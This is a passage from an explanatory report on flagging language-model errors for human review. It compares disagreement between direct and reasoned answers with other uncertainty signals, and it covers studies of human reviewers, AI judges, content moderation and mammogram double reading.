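For example, if a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another, the usual method gives a doubt score of 0.05. If their average similarity to the group's answers is 0.40, the alternative score is 0.60. Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers for each method, ten from one model or two from each of the five. The table shows accuracy when the system answered the 80% of questions with the lowest doubt scores.

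| Task | Answers from one model | Answers from five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| German-to-English translation | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The gains are modest in percentage points, but on translation the error rate among the answers given fell by almost half, from 2.8% to 1.5%. The method did worse on TruthfulQA, which Hamidieh and colleagues attribute to questions with several acceptable answers, where correct models can appear to disagree. Another possible cause is that models learned the same popular misconceptions and so agreed on wrong answers.

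The other models' answers were most useful when the first model's own answers were nearly identical. This suggests using a second model mainly when the direct and reasoned answers agree, since cases where they disagree already go to human review.

To help detect self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised AUROC on these errors from 0.79 to 0.87. But on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier for Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87 alone and 0.88 when combined with Qwen's own classifier. The improvement there may have come mostly from using a much larger model rather than from combining two classifiers.

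Different models also share errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share that matched | Match expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The last column allows for how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong. The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be chance. All four models got six of the questions wrong, including the one with the doubtful key.

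These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, who counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly 24 of Ding's 46 questions, and if all of those errors are counted, the Claude models repeated between 25% and 42% of them. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error consistently, and they used open-ended questions.

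Even a second model that repeats 40% of the errors can be worth using. In the invented table of 100 cases, 78 pairs of answers agree, and 8 of those shared answers are wrong. Suppose a second model repeats between 10% and 40% of these errors and wrongly disagrees with 7 of the 70 correct answers. Sending its disagreements to review would add 12 to 14 reviews and catch about 5 to 7 more errors, leaving one to three undetected. If each error costs $50 and each review costs $10, the operator would spend $120 to $140 on the extra reviews and avoid about $250 to $350 in losses from errors.

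Using a model from another developer should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors will be independent. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data can make the same mistake, and their agreement can make an answer look safer than it is.

### Why agreed answers still need random audits

An operator can't use the cases that the trigger or a second model flags to work out how many shared errors remain. The collision rates in these studies range from about 10% to 77%, depending on the model, the mode and the type of question. To find the rate for a particular workload, someone has to check a random sample of matching answers.

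This matters more as models improve if the trigger misses a growing share of their errors, as it did with larger models in Wu and colleagues' grade-school math tests. If the number of flags falls after an update, the system may well be making fewer errors overall, and an operator could reasonably conclude that it has become safer. But the flagged cases provide no information about the errors on which both answers agree.

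Customer complaints can't replace a random sample. People tend to report errors that they notice and that harm them, so an insurer will probably hear about more claims it wrongly refused than claims it wrongly paid.

A small audit can detect a serious failure quickly. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 agreed cases a week and checks 20 at random. If 10% of the agreed answers are wrong, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%. Collecting the 299 cases needed to support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate would take about 15 weeks. The insurer could check more of the yes-or-no decisions and claims that rely on outside documents, where shared errors are more likely, as long as it picks cases at random within each group.

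The auditor should also check facts against a source other than the document the model used, because a false statement in that document could mislead the auditor too. Recording the cause of each error helps the operator choose a remedy: a reliable reference for a missing fact, a clearer question for a misreading, or an automatic calculation for impossible numbers.

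## Comparisons with other warning signals

Instead of comparing a reasoned answer with a direct one, an operator can look for errors by generating a second reasoned answer, using the probability the model assigns to its answer, asking the model how sure it is, or asking it to check its own work. The disagreement trigger is worth using only if it finds more errors than these alternatives for the same reviewing time and computation.

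### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares two signals on the same returned answer, at the same coverage and with the same number of tokens. If one signal is applied to a majority vote and the other to a single answer, the first may look better only because the vote contains fewer errors. Deferring more cases also usually lets fewer errors through, even if those cases are poorly chosen.

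Wu and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model eight times on grade-school math, and their results show how much coverage matters. Coverage was 84.5% when the reasoned answer was compared with a direct answer and 88.4% when it was compared with a second reasoned answer. An operator can equalize coverage by randomly reviewing some cases where the answers agreed or randomly skipping some flagged cases. The table gives the resulting selective risk, assuming the model had the same error rate as in the main experiment.

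| Coverage | Direct answer as the check | Second reasoned answer as the check |
|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 88.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% |

Each check does better than the other at its own natural coverage, and their AUROCs are nearly equal, at about 0.79 for the direct answer and 0.78 for the second reasoned answer. The direct answer is the more efficient check for this model because it is usually much shorter.

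No published study seems to have compared the disagreement trigger with other signals by error rate at equal coverage and equal compute. Among studies of other signals, Hamidieh and colleagues come closest. They used equal coverage and equal numbers of answers, although ten answers from five models may not take the same compute as ten from one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) computed its signals from the same samples but reported AUROC instead of the error rate at a set coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reported error rates at equal coverage, but one of its signals needed an extra pass through the model.

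### Agreement among reasoned answers

As a warning signal, self-consistency is the share of sampled reasoned answers that match the most common one. If six of eight answers are 40, the score is 0.75. Del and colleagues compared it with stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared the two signals by average AUROC.

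| Signal | Math | Science, health and economics | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Agreement, two answers | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, two answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Checking whether two reasoned answers agree gives a yes-or-no signal, as the disagreement trigger does. It took roughly twice the computation of asking for a single answer with a confidence score, but did no better in math and worse in other areas. An operator should therefore test stated confidence before generating more samples.

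Agreement also seems to be less informative when the reasoning is long. Del and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high reasoning effort with matched token budgets, and agreement was a much better signal among the short replies than among the long ones. Because the returned answers differed between the two settings, this result doesn't show which setting an operator should use, but it does suggest that several short answers can be a useful check.

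Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled answers from four commercial models, five for each of 130 prompts. The AUROC for the spread of the answers ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Semantic entropy did about equally well on the same samples. The comparison is not very informative, because the two calculations are practically identical when the answers are numbers or option letters.

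Agreement among sampled answers can save computation even when it is a poor reason to trust an answer. In Ding's data, agreement's rank correlation with correctness was positive for every model and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping once enough samples agreed still cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate of the majority answer.

### Answer probability and entropy

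The probability a model gives its own answer requires no extra computation if the operator can see it. Entropy summarizes the probabilities of all the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely.

Reasoning can make the entropy of a model's answer a misleading warning signal, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested this with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appeared in a photograph. Among the "yes" answers of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision model, answer entropy separated wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.90. For the thinking version of the model, the AUROC was 0.49, about chance. The average entropy of the words in the thinking model's reasoning chain still reached an AUROC of 0.65.

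These figures are rough because the thinking model made only 34 false "yes" errors. The collapse also didn't happen in GLM-4.1V, another thinking model, where answer entropy scored 0.72 and chain entropy 0.76.

Singal then had the thinking Qwen model decline to answer when its reply was unclear or its reasoning was among the longest. It answered 62.7% of the questions and got 93.8% of those right. Removing the unclear replies alone raised accuracy from 71.0% to 91.1%. The non-thinking model, using answer entropy to decide when to decline, reached 96.7% accuracy at almost the same coverage. An operator with simple questions like these would do better to turn thinking off than to search the reasoning for a stronger signal.

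*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports a related change between two modes of the same model. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For Qwen3-8B, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off (a weight of +0.129) and lowered it with reasoning on (−0.176). The signals overlap, so the sign of one weight is not conclusive, but an operator shouldn't assume that the same probability threshold works in both modes.

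Entropy measured over several samples misses the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such errors in a small Qwen model and showed how they can keep the error rate from falling below a certain level. With entropy alone, Ministral 8B could not get below 15% error on biomedical questions unless it declined to answer nearly all of them.

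The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. On trivia questions, the probe did better than semantic entropy for Qwen (AUROC 0.89 against 0.84) but worse for Ministral (0.75 against 0.82). The probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, while the trigger needs neither.

### Stated confidence and self-verification

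A model's stated confidence is easy to obtain, but its quality as a warning signal varies greatly. For Del and colleagues' reasoning models, its AUROC with one answer per question was 0.79 in business and 0.57 in law. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave the highest confidence rating to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for entropy from a single pass.

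In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the facts they needed to answer a question, rate their confidence in each, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. Across eleven models and 817 questions about common misconceptions, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. They gave wrong answers to 8.9% of all questions, compared with 13.1% under ordinary step-by-step prompting.

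Some of that fall comes from answering fewer questions. Declining 12.4% of questions at random would have lowered the figure to about 11.5%. Şenol classed 31% of the abstentions as correct and the rest as lost value. If a person reviewed those cases, roughly three in ten reviews would prevent an error, which is enough to pay for a $10 review when an error costs $50. The method takes three requests per question instead of one, so it doesn't meet the equal-cost condition either.

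In self-verification, the model gives an answer and then judges whether the answer is right. Phalod measured the probability of "True" when the model was asked for this judgment, and compared it with two scores from the original answering pass, the average and the sum of an option's token log-probabilities. These are the error rates for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

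| Signal | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 37% | 36% | 44% | 39% |
| Self-verification | 27% | 12% | 40% | 35% |
| Total log-probability | 24% | 15% | 38% | 26% |

Self-verification and the average score are applied to the same answers, so the large gain on ARC comes from better identifying which answers are wrong. But the average score was a weak baseline there. The model was wrong on 40% of all ARC questions, and using that score to decline half of them lowered the error rate only to 36%. The total score did better than self-verification in three of the four columns without an extra pass. However, it sometimes selects a different option, so part of its advantage may come from better answers.

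The results were worse for other models. On TruthfulQA, self-verification lowered AUROC from 0.61 to 0.49 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 0.56 to 0.36 for TinyLlama. An AUROC of 0.36 means that TinyLlama's wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to confirm it when asked to check its answer, and the "are you sure?" check that Madhwal and colleagues tested has the same weakness.

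### Using confidence to decide whether to reason

Several systems have a model reason only when confidence in its direct answer is low. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested four measures of confidence: stated confidence, self-verification, the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the margin between the two most likely tokens. If the direct answer scored below a threshold, the model answered again with reasoning.

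They compared each measure with choosing the same number of questions at random. If reasoning is used on a share *r* of questions, random choice gives an expected accuracy of

(1 − *r*) × direct accuracy + *r* × reasoned accuracy.

The best measure depended on the model. For GPT-OSS-20B, token probability and margin beat random choice, but stated confidence and self-verification often did worse. Self-verification worked best for Qwen3-32B. No measure consistently beat random choice for Qwen3-8B. With the right measure, the two larger models could skip reasoning on 30–40% of questions without losing accuracy, or 25–30% when the researchers set the threshold on separate data.

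The savings also depended on the task. They were large on commonsense questions and small on grade-school math, where direct answers were rarely good enough. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) found that methods for choosing when to think beat random choice by a clear margin for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that the differences between methods shrank at 7 billion parameters.

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026; a different Ding from the one who studied agreement) describes a system for decisions with fixed options, such as routing customer requests, comparing dates and solving chess puzzles. The system reads the probability of each option before any reasoning, and has the model reason if the leading option isn't probable enough. On 8,359 decisions, Qwen3.5-27B was right 62.2% of the time when answering directly and 82.7% after reasoning. The system's accuracy was within about a percentage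 point of the higher figure, but it used reasoning on 62.4% of the decisions, more than the researchers' limit of 50%.

In chess, the system sent 97.8% of the puzzles to reasoning, but accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. The model's uncertainty about its direct answers was justified, but reasoning rarely corrected them. In date comparisons, the system also sent nearly all of the questions to reasoning, but there accuracy rose from 35.5% to 99.0%.

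### Needing more reasoning and needing a person

Reasoning is worth buying when it is likely to change a wrong answer into a right one. Its expected gain in accuracy is

chance that only the reasoned answer is right − chance that only the direct answer is right.

Human review is worth paying for when the system's answer is likely to be wrong and the reviewer is likely to do better. Reasoning was not worthwhile on the chess puzzles, but review by a strong chess player would be, because more than half of the reasoned answers were still wrong. By contrast, a reviewer would find only about one error in every hundred date comparisons.

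In one of ThinkJev's tests, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-27B whether each decision could be made at a glance. Its replies were worse than option probabilities at predicting errors in the direct answers (AUROC 0.71 against 0.80), but better at identifying the decisions that thinking would fix.

The study's counts also imply these ranges of results for Qwen3.5-27B if the system returned the reasoned answer and sent every disagreement to a person. The lower figures apply if the two answers always match when both are wrong, and the higher ones apply if they never do.

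| Decisions | Reasoned answer wrong | Only reasoned right | Only direct right | Deferred | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19.2% | 7.0% | 3.8% | 11–26% | 35–73% |
| Public reasoning tests | 21.6% | 23.2% | 3.7% | 27–45% | 14–48% |
| Multi-step and chess | 12.5% | 37.3% | 2.2% | 39–50% | 5–25% |

For routine decisions, at least 35% of the flagged answers would be wrong, nearly twice the rate among all the reasoned answers. In the worst case, though, the trigger would catch only a fifth of the errors. Some of these "errors" may be questionable, because another model wrote the answer key for almost half of the decisions. On multi-step decisions, most disagreements only show that the question needed reasoning, which the model has already done.

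With a smaller model from the same family, reading the direct answer took about 53 milliseconds after the model had processed the prompt, while thinking took a median of 30 seconds. For decisions with fixed options, the trigger would therefore add very little computing time, and almost all the extra time it required would be the reviewers'.

### Comparing written reasoning with programs

Escalating a question when two differently structured solutions disagree goes back to Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. They wanted to use the expensive GPT-4 only when the cheaper GPT-3.5 wasn't enough. GPT-3.5 solved each problem in two ways, by reasoning in words and by writing a short program that was then run.

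In one version, the system compared the most common answer from each method, accepted the answer if the two matched, and otherwise passed the question to GPT-4. This works like the disagreement trigger, except that a program replaces the direct answer and a stronger model replaces the human reviewer. Another version pooled all the answers and accepted the most common one if its share was high enough.

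The systems that mixed words and programs averaged about 92.9% correct across six sets of reasoning problems, at 40% of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. GPT-4 alone averaged 93.1%. The researchers chose sample sizes that made the checks roughly equal in cost, so their comparison is fairer than most. However, they measured the accuracy of the whole cascade, including GPT-4's answers.

Mixing reasoning in words with writing programs worked better than sampling either method repeatedly. In the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 often repeated a mistake when it reasoned in words again, even after seeing different worked examples, but made a different mistake when it wrote a program. Writing a program also leaves the arithmetic to the computer. However, the two methods would probably still share a misreading of the question, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared misunderstandings.

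Later systems moved the comparison inside a single hybrid model. *DART* (2026) samples two answers with thinking off and accepts them if they match. If they differ, it turns thinking on and uses the spread of the answers to set how long the model may think. Wu and colleagues' JointThinking instead compares a direct answer with a reasoned one and has the model reconsider. Arana and colleagues ask for step-by-step reasoning only when five samples vary. Their method used fewer tokens than asking for reasoning every time, with comparable accuracy.

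Escalation helps only if the next stage is better at the questions it receives. In Ding's simulation on hard science questions and competition math, escalating low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1 gave at most 36% accuracy, while using the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%.

### When combining signals should help

A second signal helps most when it ranks cases that the first one leaves tied. Take the reasoned answers in the invented table, where the trigger's AUROC is 0.70. If we pick a random wrong answer and a random right one, the trigger ranks the pair correctly 47% of the time and leaves it tied 46% of the time. Suppose stated confidence puts a share *A* of the tied pairs in the right order. The combined AUROC is then

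0.47 + 0.46 × *A*.

With *A* at 0.5, which is guessing, this is still 0.70. With *A* at 0.7, it rises to about 0.80.

That increase may not help if the operator keeps reviewing the same number of cases. If confidence only breaks ties, the 22 cases with differing answers still come first in the queue, so an operator who reviews exactly 22 will miss the same 8 errors as before. Confidence helps when the operator reviews more or fewer cases, because it lets them add the most doubtful agreed answers or leave out the least doubtful flagged cases.

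Del and colleagues' best result probably works similarly. They averaged stated confidence with the agreement score, which is either 0.5 or 1 with two samples. Stated confidence can therefore outweigh a disagreement only when it differs by more than 50 points between two cases. Otherwise, it mainly ranks cases within the agreed and disagreed groups. Two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either one alone. The gain was largest in math and with few samples, where the two signals were least correlated.

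Adding signals that draw on new information has also helped. Phillips and colleagues found that adding the trained probe to entropy improved results for most combinations of method and question set, but not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. Adding other models' answers to self-consistency cut the area under the risk-coverage curve by more than 20% on two of Hamidieh and colleagues' tasks. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that comparing two models' predictions word by word predicted wrong answers to MATH500 problems better than one model's entropy did (AUROC 0.77 against 0.72).

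Combining signals that mostly repeat each other adds little. Althoubi's six-signal formula improved on simple agreement by only about 0.012 on average. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that a single answer's uncertainty predicted failures much less well than agreement did, and that adding it to agreement gave gains too small to distinguish from chance. In *ThinkJev*, a formula trained to predict errors from option probabilities and the at-a-glance question relied almost entirely on the probabilities and did no better than the probabilities alone.

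None of these studies combined stated confidence with a comparison of direct and reasoned answers, but an operator could easily test the combination on past cases. Suppose low stated confidence picks out ten of the 78 agreed cases in the invented table. Reviewing them costs $100, so at $50 per error the review is worthwhile only if they include more than two of the 8 shared errors. Ten agreed cases picked at random would include about one such error.

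## Studies of handing cases to human reviewers

Sending a case to a person prevents an error only if that person reaches the right answer. Most calculations so far have assumed a reviewer who is always right. No published trial or deployment seems to have triggered human review based only on disagreement between a model's direct and reasoned answers. The closest system comes from the online retailer Wayfair.

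### Direct and reasoned answers at Wayfair

In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that decides whether a photo can be the main picture in a product listing. The photo must meet eleven rules, such as having no added text and keeping the product as the main focus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite checks it with thinking either off or on. A small trained model, the router, uses the photo and the listing to predict whether each mode will be right, then chooses the direct answer, the reasoned answer or a person. The router doesn't compare the two answers, so the system doesn't use disagreement between them as a trigger for human review.

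However, the researchers ran both modes on 1,405 labelled test photos, so their results show how the trigger would have performed. The direct answer was right for 68.0% of the photos, the reasoned answer for 69.3%, and at least one of them for 79.1%. Each photo is either acceptable or not, so two wrong answers always match. The random and disagreement rows below are calculated from these figures, and every row assumes that human decisions are correct.

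| How the system picks cases for review | Photos reviewed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No review, reasoned answer only | 0% | 69.3% |
| At random | 20.9% | 75.7% |
| Direct and reasoned answers disagree | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| Low stated confidence | 20.0% | 82.0% |
| Trained router | 21.7% | 82.8% |

For about the same amount of review, sending photos to a person when the direct and reasoned answers disagreed would have worked better than choosing photos at random but worse than using stated confidence. This trigger would have caught only 32% of the reasoned answer's errors, and it would have missed all of the roughly 294 photos that both modes got wrong. The router sent about 155 of those photos to a person, because Lyu and colleagues had trained it to predict when both modes would fail.

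The cases where both modes were wrong came from the subjective rules. In 17% of photos, both modes misjudged whether the product was the main focus, but they were never both wrong about added text. Reviewers can also disagree about subjective rules, so counting their decisions as correct probably overstates the accuracy of every method that uses review. The router needed 6,550 labelled training photos to gain less than a percentage point over stated confidence, which needed only a threshold.

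### Deferring cases with long reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning can also be a warning sign, and measuring it requires only one answer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested this signal on 500 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. They ranked each model's replies by number of tokens and deferred the longest ones to a human expert.

Qwen3 235B got 14 problems wrong, or 2.8%. Deferring the longest 7.5% of its replies brought the error rate among the rest below 1%. At least 10 of the 14 errors must therefore have been among the 38 or so deferred problems, so the flag's precision was at least 26%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate fell from about 6% to 4% at the same deferral rate, and to 3% when the system deferred 20% of the problems. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's tuning of the thinking process has weakened the link between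 length and difficulty.

They assumed that the expert answers every question instantly and correctly, but the deferred problems are competition math that a strong model found difficult. A person who got about 10 of those 38 problems wrong would cancel the improvement for Qwen3.

The "fail fast" version puts Llama 3.1 405B, a quicker model without a reasoning stage, in front of the reasoning model. Llama answers a question and estimates the probability that its answer is true. If the probability is high, the system returns the answer. If it is very low, the system sends the question straight to the expert. Otherwise, the question goes to the reasoning model.

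When Llama handled half of the questions in this way, the average response time with Qwen3 fell by 28%. At 12 seconds per question for Llama and 126 for Qwen3, the saving should have been about 40%, but the questions that still reached Qwen3 were harder and took it longer. Accuracy on the questions answered without the expert, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 99% to 96%. With Llama handling half of the questions, the system had to defer 15–20% of questions to the expert to get below the error rate of the reasoning model alone, so much of the expert's time would go into making up for the faster model's mistakes.

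### Automated judges that escalate

When an AI judge's confidence in a verdict is low, the case can go to a stronger AI judge before a person reviews it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no text. If the highest probability was below a threshold, the system sent the case to GPT-6 Astra.

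On 1,610 pairs of replies, the system escalated 31% to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new, harder question sets, it had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. Each GPT-6 Astra verdict costs about a cent, compared with $10 to send the same case to a person.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse reply was more elaborately written. Among pairs where JEV was at least 90% confident, its error rate rose from 1.5% on easy pairs to 7.9% on pairs of this kind. Escalation also can't fix an error that both judges make. On the 2,332 items where JEV gave its verdict a probability of 100%, JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but 2, and both were wrong on roughly 50.

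Some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A member of the research team checked disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. On one set of factual questions, both judges were marked wrong on 26 of the items checked, but the evidence didn't support the key for 24 of them.

A judge can also be unsure because experts disagree about a case, and another expert's opinion may then settle very little. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this from the judge's own ignorance. Suppose a judge predicts a 50–50 split on two cases, one where 50 experts have already voted and split evenly, and another where nobody has voted. The usual uncertainty score is the same for both, but we would learn much more from a new vote on the second.

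Lail tested the idea on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Sending experts the 10% of cases with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing cases by the usual score removed 8.2. Choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the more elaborate method was only slightly better here.

Stated confidence did badly in a separate test with weighted dice. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, and 15 when it had a detailed description and predicted the rolls almost perfectly. The good result for stated confidence at Wayfair may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

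### Contested cases and costly cases

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found a related problem in content moderation. The study used 142,658 online comments, each recorded with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. A cheap model gave the probability that each comment was toxic and answered further questions, such as whether it was a threat or an insult.

Yadav compared two signals for choosing which comments to escalate. One was how close the main probability was to 50%. The other was how undecided the model was across six narrower questions about types of toxicity. The second signal was better at finding the comments that divided the raters most, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.46. But it was hardly better than random choice at reducing the cost of decisions, while the first signal was clearly better.

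Under the penalties Yadav set, human review helps most with comments that only one rater in six calls toxic, rather than with the most contested ones. The penalty was 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for asking a person. If a share *p* of raters call a comment toxic, the average penalty is 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it. When the raters split evenly, removal averages 0.5, the same as asking a person. When one rater in six calls the comment toxic, leaving it up and removing it both average about 0.83, so asking a person lowers the penalty by 0.33.

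The main probability did well partly by luck. It was badly calibrated: when it was 50%, only about 24% of raters on average called the comment toxic, fairly close to one in six. If errors were weighted differently, that advantage could disappear. Yadav recommends calibrating the probabilities and escalating the comments for which the better automatic action has the highest expected loss.

Nobody has tested whether the disagreement trigger mainly finds cases that people also disagree about or cases where the model makes a serious mistake. If a model answers "toxic" directly and "not toxic" after reasoning, people may disagree about the comment too. A moderation team that wants human judgment on contested speech may want to see those comments, while a team trying to reduce serious mistakes may not.

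### How carefully people read the reasoning

A reviewer who receives a model's chain of thought may not find the mistake in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral judgment, with a picture, a short scenario and the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail or removing a step. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

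| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No added error | 16% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 |

Participants who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). They looked for errors first, so finding one may have lowered their agreement, and the correlation doesn't show that agreement makes people read less carefully. The effect of wording is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants reported errors in 47% of cases with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording, although their trust in the system stayed the same.

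Missing steps, like the one in the car-wash mistake, are a particular concern for human review because they were also the most common fault in the models' unedited reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that disagreement between a user and a model could prompt a closer check of the reasoning, but didn't test this. An operator could instead ask reviewers to write down what the answer depends on before they read the model's reasoning.

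### Whether to show reviewers the model's answers

In the experiments closest to this question, people saw one answer from a model, or none, rather than both a direct and a reasoned answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photos contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photos, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right about half of them. For each photo, participants saw the model's prediction, a note that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

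People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People relied on the prediction most when they were unsure of their own answer.

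The participants also tended to have trouble with the photos that were hard for the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66% of the photos it had classified correctly but only 51% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. In the project's earlier records, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of photos in general. The volunteers and the participants were different people, but the gap shows that a reviewer's average accuracy can be a misleading guide to their accuracy on flagged cases.

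Telling people that a model has deferred can have side effects. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with acute breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. On diagnoses where the model's prediction was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw the model's wrong prediction.

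Hiding the model's prediction and displaying "the model defers to you" partly restored the clinicians' accuracy. But clinicians who saw this message left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians working without AI did, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. Reviewers of insurance claims might likewise treat a flag as evidence about the claim, so an operator should check whether flags change how often they approve claims.

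These results favor hiding the model's answers at first. On a yes-or-no question, reviewers who know that the two answers differ already know that one was yes and the other no, so showing them both without labels adds nothing. On open-ended questions, reviewers who see two answers may wrongly assume that one must be right. Reviewers could record their own answer first and then see the model's two answers in random order, which might still help them catch their mistakes. An operator can test this by randomly assigning flagged cases to different displays.

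### Double reading of mammograms

For years, breast cancer screening has used disagreement to trigger review on a large scale. In Norway, two radiologists independently score each set of images. If either sees anything suspicious, they discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. A third radiologist joins them if they can't agree.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. The two radiologists disagreed about 7.4% of them. After discussion, the program called back about a quarter of these women and found 697 cancers, which was 23% of all the cancers found at screening and one for every 51 disagreements. With the $10 reviews and $50 errors used earlier, a yield of 2% would be far too low to justify review, but a missed cancer does much more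 harm than a $50 error.

Other programs report somewhat different yields. At one unit in Northern Ireland, Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, counted 40 cancers among 815 disagreements, or about one in 20. In a Dutch program with 99,013 screenings, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that the second radiologist added 82 cancers to the 616 the first had detected, but also led to callbacks for 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer.

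Many cancers also went undetected when radiologists agreed. In Norway, 911 women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, and in 735 of these cases (81%) both radiologists had scored the images as normal. Most of these were probably not reading errors, because earlier reviews found that only 20–25% of such cancers were visible on the previous images when radiologists looked again knowing the outcome.

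The discussions also missed cancers, as another 117 of the 911 women had been discussed and cleared. Women cleared after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings as women whose images both radiologists had scored as normal. A flag can therefore still be informative after a reviewer has dismissed it, so operators should include cleared cases in their audits.

Two radiologists' readings are only loosely comparable to a language model's two answers, because the readings come from different people. Norway's program used 196 radiologists, each with their own training and habits. Two radiologists can still miss the same faint sign, but they probably share fewer errors than one model's direct and reasoned answers do.

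### A staffing example

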